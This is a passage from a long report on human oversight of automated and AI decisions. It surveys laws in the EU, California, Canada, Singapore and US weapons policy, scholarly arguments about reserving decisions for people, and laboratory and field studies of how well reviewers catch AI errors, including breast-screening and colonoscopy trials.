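California's privacy regulations define human involvement much as the UK draft does. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business makes a significant decision without this involvement, such as one about a loan, a job or medical treatment, it must give notice and usually let people opt out of the technology. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the result. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

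The EU requires online platforms to involve people at the appeal stage. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform may use software alone to remove a post or suspend an account. But if the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, "and not solely on the basis of automated means". This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers on a service that handles millions of posts. However, "supervision" is loose enough that a platform might argue that an employee overseeing a queue of AI-written answers meets this requirement.

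### A system that people can oversee

The laws above depend on whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements starting with the design of the system, but only for uses the Act classes as high-risk. These include hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so Article 14 does not cover the burst-pipe customer.

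Its first paragraph requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second makes the aim of oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

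The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the AI must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the right-hand column are about a hypothetical health insurer that sets its premiums with AI.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What that might require |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known faults, and an alert when premiums in one district jump |
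| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training, or test cases with planted errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A tested explanation of what a risk score of 0.9 means |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that changes the premium before the customer gets the quote |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A halt that leaves no quote half-calculated |

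The fifth paragraph is the strictest. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Those are the areas where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception removes much of the protection.

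Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 covers power and access to facts fairly well. It addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias, which doesn't ensure that overseers resist it, and it doesn't address good intentions. Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But an employer could still pay its overseers by the number of cases they close, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

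Nobody can yet judge the article by its results because legislators postponed it. It will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

### Involvement in proportion to impact

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when a system could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid the directive by having someone sign the output. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines how much human involvement is required.

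| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person intervenes at set points and makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As for level III |

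A department can lower its score with safeguards such as consultation and data checks. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for these, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. A system that starts at 58% then drops from level III to level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good safeguards may well justify that, but they don't make it any easier to compensate a benefit claimant for a mistake.

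Under Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), an organisation rates the severity and probability of the harm its system could cause, then chooses whether a person makes the decisions, supervises the system or is not involved. In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents. It combines operating limits with approval by advising organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also advises them to check that the oversight still works, which is unusual among official texts.

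Scaling human involvement by a decision's impact doesn't account for the reviewer's own mistakes. In the earlier worked example, where either kind of mistake cost 400 euros, the reviewer was worth using only when the AI's chance of error was above 5.6%. If both costs rise a hundredfold, to 40,000 euros, the threshold falls only to 4.8%, because her pay becomes negligible by comparison but her mistakes are as expensive as the AI's. If the AI is wrong on 2% of such cases, requiring her to review them makes the results worse, however high the stakes. A government may still want a person involved for the sake of respect or accountability, but if it wants fewer errors, it has to give her more time, better evidence or a colleague.

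### Human judgement over weapons

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the department uses while avoiding the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them.

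American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgement over the use of force differs from control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the place, time and kind of target, then leave the exact moment of attack to the weapon. This relies on operating limits, as in the claims office example. It falls well short of Article 36's demand for control over each attack, but it suits missile defence, where a person could not approve every shot in time. Its weakness, as with any limit set in advance, is that the commander's judgement covers only the circumstances she foresaw.

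There is still no international treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

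### Should some decisions be reserved for people?

Most of these rules assume that a person adds something a better machine could not. Defenders of that view usually appeal to dignity or answerability. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike software, a juror could one day stand trial, and knows it. John Tasioulas argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that even if a machine passed the right sentence on a criminal, something of value would be missing, because the machine can't take responsibility for the sentence or face the defendant as a fellow citizen.

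In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, the chance to take part, and the giving of reasons, and doubts that they support one. He argues that people are not generally more accurate than machines. Human decisions are also hard to inspect, because officials have biases they don't notice and the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them. People can take part in an automated process too, if someone asks them for the facts beforehand. Huq would rather let people go to court for a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also let them challenge discrimination or unfair procedure.

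His argument is strong against anyone who wants a person involved mainly for accuracy. It is weaker against the claim about role reversal, which would hold even if the machine never erred. His remedy is also hard for a single customer to use, because calibration can only be measured across many decisions. The burst-pipe customer can show that her policy began on 4 May, but to show that the AI is badly calibrated she would need thousands of other people's files and an expert to analyse them. A regulator or consumer group could, and perhaps should, bring that case for her, but she would still want someone to read her letter.

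Defenders of human decisions also have a problem, because a reviewer who clicks through 500 claims a day doesn't meet anybody as a fellow citizen. If dignity is the reason for a human decision, the person deciding needs time to listen, and no office can provide that for 10,000 claims a day. This suggests reserving a few kinds of decision for people, such as criminal sentences or taking a child into care, where the judgment is partly moral and the person affected has most reason to want a hearing. For a small claim, such as one for a freezer of spoiled food, most customers would presumably prefer to be paid the same day.

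### Rules that may protect the tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. He argues against all three approaches because, in practice, they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The research he reviews suggests that people are poor at this, and that explanations and training do little to help.

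If so, a rule that requires oversight can do harm. Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags benefit claimants for fraud, and critics object that it is often wrong. The city replies that a caseworker makes every final decision, as the rule requires. That makes the faulty software acceptable, and the city buys it. When the software wrongly flags a family and the caseworker agrees, she is blamed instead of the people who chose the software, although she had no good way of knowing that the flag was wrong.

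Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency rather than let the software decide alone. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that people are there to do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They want the law to specify the person's role and equip them for it. A caseworker who can't spot a bad fraud score may still be able to hear the family out and delay the loss of their benefits. That answers Green only if the city is honest about her role and doesn't present her as a check on accuracy.

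Another reply is that a weak rule can be better than none. Uber's drivers had a case because the law required a person to be involved and nobody was. Green could answer that Uber might have avoided the fine by hiring a few people to click "confirm", and the Amsterdam judgment is only partly reassuring, because it took a lawsuit to expose a symbolic review.

His own proposal would delay the use of new tools, including some that would have made better decisions than overworked officials. It also fits private companies badly, because an insurer has no electorate to approve its plans. A regulator could still use the part about evidence by asking the insurer how often its reviewers, under their actual workload, catch the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it. None of the general rules on human involvement described here requires an organisation to report either rate.

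## Laboratory experiments with people who check AI output

In an experiment, researchers know which of the AI's outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors themselves. They can measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they override correct outputs, whereas an insurer would have to reinvestigate its claims to learn the same. Researchers can also give two groups the same errors and change one thing about the review, such as when the AI's answer appears.

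### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. This is the meta-analysis that the READY researchers cite. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Because the tasks had different scoring systems, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

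$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score alone}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. If $s$ is 10 points on a test, a $g$ of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an average $g$ of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first comparison matters to an employer that has to keep a person in the job, perhaps because the law requires it. The second matters to an employer that is free to choose, because on average it would have got better results by using only the better of the two.

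One group of researchers in the collection got both outcomes with the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

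The other experiments show the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are much stronger evidence about deciding with AI advice than about referral or audits.

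The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options ($g$ of −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, people and AI together did better than either alone ($g$ of 0.19), but there were only 34 results and the true gain could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think the combination does better in creation tasks because the work divides more naturally. A person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

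Most of these experiments used AI that is now old, but a newer meta-analysis suggests that the problem persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in their earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ of 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ of −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this average loss had disappeared in the earlier meta-analysis when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was going away.

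The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis found larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the earlier guess about creation tasks, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

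In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), working with even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's scores by an average of 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised them by 24. These gains are relative to people working alone, the easier of the two standards. The paper attributes success with AI to a skill that includes asking it the right things and checking its answers for errors.

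### Physicians and a failing AI

Averages across tasks do not show what happens when the AI is wrong. A randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

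At the start, the physicians were less accurate than the AI they were checking. If the AI was wrong about every recording at the end, each right answer was a correction, and the physicians caught about 58% of its errors. That is close to the 60% assumed for the claims office, and it isn't a bad result for single cases. But the physicians were much worse at noticing that the system had broken down. Only six of them (12.5%) said without being asked that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

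An arrangement that relies on a reviewer to report a failing AI may miss the problem, because a physician can reject one answer after another and treat each as an isolated mistake. Software that counted the rejections would have shown the failure quickly, since the physicians were overruling the AI on more than half of the recordings. Neely reports that the researchers also favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

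The final block also differed from the others because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder recordings rather than trust in the AI. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

### Judging first

Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", designing a task so that people have to think before accepting a suggestion. These physicians didn't perform better. In the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

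An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs had similar effects, so the researchers pooled their results.

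| On questions the AI got wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that participants caught, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. The forced participants must therefore have rejected more of the AI's good advice, scoring about 67% on the questions it got right, compared with 72% without forcing.

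Experts behave similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often than those who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their diagnosis and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Contrary to a common objection, diagnosing first took no extra time, but these radiologists found the AI less useful.

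Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer seems to make people rely less on the AI in general, without making them better at telling when it is wrong. Whether this helps depends on how good their own judgement is in the cases the AI gets wrong. In the meal experiment, people without AI got about half of those questions right, so they had a lot to gain from ignoring it. The physicians in the final block had recordings whose sound and display disagreed, so their first impressions were probably poor, and people tend to stick to their first answer.

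That doesn't fully explain why they did worse than the other group, since moving away from an AI that is always wrong should help. A physician whose first guess matched the AI's wrong answer may have taken the match as confirmation. With only 48 physicians, some of the 13-point gap could also be due to chance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, which suggests that the result wasn't a fluke. In that experiment, with 373 people, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

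### Overseers and discrimination

To stop an AI from discriminating, a reviewer has to recognise its bias and avoid adding her own. The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals can do this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

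The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group had no AI, and a second had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

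The warning made little difference, and participants followed the two AIs equally often. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred about as much with either AI as without one.

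Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. So people can override an AI often without removing its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

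The experiment is good evidence against relying on individual overseers to prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about audits, because each participant saw only 12 pairs and nobody showed them the pattern in their own choices. An insurer that compared refusal rates across districts would have information that none of these professionals had.

### People who oversee agents

The reviewers in these experiments checked one answer at a time, but someone who oversees a software agent may have to find a single bad step in a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, part of a system called Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code for a user.

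In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure. The estimate was in the record, but the record was long and repetitive.

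The second study tested shorter summaries. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy but doesn't show mistakes in how the agent carried out each step.

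For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. Their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%.

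The small rise came only from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, two with the old display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect this was because of the green check marks beside each requirement, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. An organisation that judged the display by its users' speed and confidence would have thought it a clear success. However, with 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

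Hidden errors in code are at least as hard to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it failed the supplied tests, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two it contained a "silent defect" that the tests missed, such as a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

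Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required tests, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came from more general checks. To catch the billing error, a participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, and then see that the balance should be zero.

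In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An employer therefore can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. A record of which checks reviewers ran would be more useful than a count, because most participants who missed the defect had checked something.

### Better decisions and less responsibility

Another way to help overseers is to remove their bad options. *Don't blame me* tested this with 274 people who watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six available or greyed out some it classed as unsafe, leaving one, two or four. In the first nine videos, a safe action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants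 experienced a failure before they rated their responsibility.

Participants with one available action decided faster and more accurately than the rest, but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

A person with one available action is in nearly the same position as a reviewer who can only approve or reject a finished draft. People with one action did better because the AI was right every time, and it would have done as well without them. This design therefore doesn't help an organisation that wants a person to catch errors. It also makes the person feel less answerable for the decision, which is a problem if the organisation wants her there to answer for it. Reducing the options from six to two didn't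 make people feel less responsible, but it didn't improve accuracy either. On responsibility, the experiment measured only how people felt after an imaginary crash, and someone can be responsible without feeling it.

### Remedies compared

Explanations are the most studied remedy, but the results conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their first meta-analysis, but in their second, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations. One possible reason is that the second analysis compared people using AI with people working alone. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its errors. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, warn that some remedies make over-reliance worse by implying that the AI suits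 the task better than it does.

An explanation helps people catch errors if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this. In the burst-pipe claim, the reviewer can check a date in seconds if the explanation is "refused because the policy began on 4 May", with a link to the policy. If it is "refused because the damage pattern suggests gradual wear", she has to assess the damage herself.

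One popular proposal, which Neely recommends, is to add known errors to reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. This would measure the catch rate but would not necessarily raise it. The closest evidence on whether it would comes from the coding experiment, where some participants met a silent defect soon after code that had visibly failed. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness does fade that fast, an insurer would have to plant errors often, and each one would take a reviewer's time away from a real claim.

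The same experiment suggests that training might help. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They checked no more often than before, but were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Since everyone got the feedback, some of the improvement may be due to ordinary practice. Skill in the work itself also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer might therefore do better to train reviewers in policies and plumbing than in AI.

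Feedback could also help reduce bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but its experiment did not test this.

Limits on workload have the least direct support. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. But they chose how long to spend, and some of the extra time went on the fix. In the meal experiment, a forced wait of 30 seconds worked about as well as making their own judgment first, which suggests that a little time can help if people spend it on the problem. Neither result shows how many claims a day is too many.

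| Remedy | Best measured effect | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first and other forcing | Participants corrected 27% of the AI's errors instead of 8% | No gain in overall accuracy; no benefit for the physicians |
| Explanations | Less over-reliance when checking is easier than the task | No significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis; can increase trust in wrong answers |
| Planted errors | Participants fixed 50% of silent defects straight after a visible failure | 9% after one correct task in between; a small and indirect test |
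| Training and feedback | Fixes rose from 28% to 51% after feedback | No group without feedback |
| Workload limits | A 30-second wait worked about as well as judging first | No test of a reviewer's daily load |

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing methods that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome. An experiment participant will put up with this for an hour, but a reviewer who has to do it 48 times a day may start typing anything into the text box just to see the AI's answer.

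### From the laboratory to the office

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most offices. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meal questions. In the test of the new display, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants encountered four wrong answers in an hour. A claims reviewer who reads 48 files a day, with an AI that is wrong on 5% of them, would encounter two or three errors a day. If people check less carefully when errors are rare, she will catch a smaller share of them than the participants did. She may also have to notice a gradual decline in the AI's performance, which is harder to see than the sudden collapse that most of the physicians failed to report.

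Low stakes probably push the results the other way. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get more checking. A programmer whose own customers will receive the bills has a better reason to test a refund. Real reviewers can also do things an experiment rarely allows, such as phoning the plumber.

Many participants were not experts either. The people who judged meals were online workers who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, few of those who supervised the drone are likely to have flown one, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. In the second meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the results, because the radiologists and the human resources staff were experienced professionals.

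Long-term use is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, most of them engineering students, judged an AI's answers about seven short videos. After each video, they said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the output, or leave the task to it entirely. The odds of a more trusting choice rose by about 22% with each video, even after allowing for how much participants said they trusted the AI. These choices were stated intentions, and the fixed order in which some participants saw the videos may account for part of the trend. The session took about 15 minutes, whereas a reviewer may check the same system for years, long enough to learn its typical mistakes or to forget how to judge a claim without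 it.

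## Field trials and records from systems in use

Researchers have studied human control in hospitals and courts during ordinary work. The strongest of these studies are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random which cases get the AI, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Organisations also keep records of overrides, approvals and appeals. These records cover many more cases than a trial can, but usually nobody knows which of the decisions were right.

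### Breast screening with one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI could decide which scans need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in this group had a single reader.

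This resembles referral, except that a person reads every case and the AI only selects which cases get a second reading. The first four rows of results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the fifth follows from them by subtraction. The last row comes from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

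| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The single readers could still have missed cancers that a second reader would have caught. Such misses would raise the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

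ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show something more modest, that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so they succeeded, though not by much. A hospital can conclude that this arrangement saves a great deal of reading without missing many more cancers. It can't yet conclude that the arrangement misses fewer.

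The sensitivity figures look better. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. But the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the standard group had 355, when randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have surfaced later, in which case finding them early was useful. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round should help distinguish the two, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if the extra ones were early finds.

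The trial compared two complete arrangements, so its results can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reading from the effect of the marks on the image. It also doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all used the same AI system and the same type of mammography machine. Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

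Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test two independent readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes this trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The AI and one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI alone found about 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third trial, in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, adding AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review calculates an average for the three trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

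Like MASAI, larger studies of ordinary practice found higher cancer detection with AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so some of that gap could come from differences between the women or their radiologists. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

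### Whether people lose the skill

Two years of follow-up can show what happened to the patients, but a hospital also needs to know whether its doctors get worse at working without the AI, because they would then be of less use when it fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that detects growths on the video, but only in some examinations.

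The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall, because something else may have changed too. Among other differences, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. That should have raised the rate, which makes the fall more worrying. But Zhou notes that it is unclear how patients came to be examined without AI in the later period. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and doctors who hurry find less. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

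*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for this question. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
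|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the doctors' skill had apparently not changed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed worry, and Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.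 An insurer could watch for it cheaply by having each reviewer decide a few claims a month without the AI and comparing the results over time.

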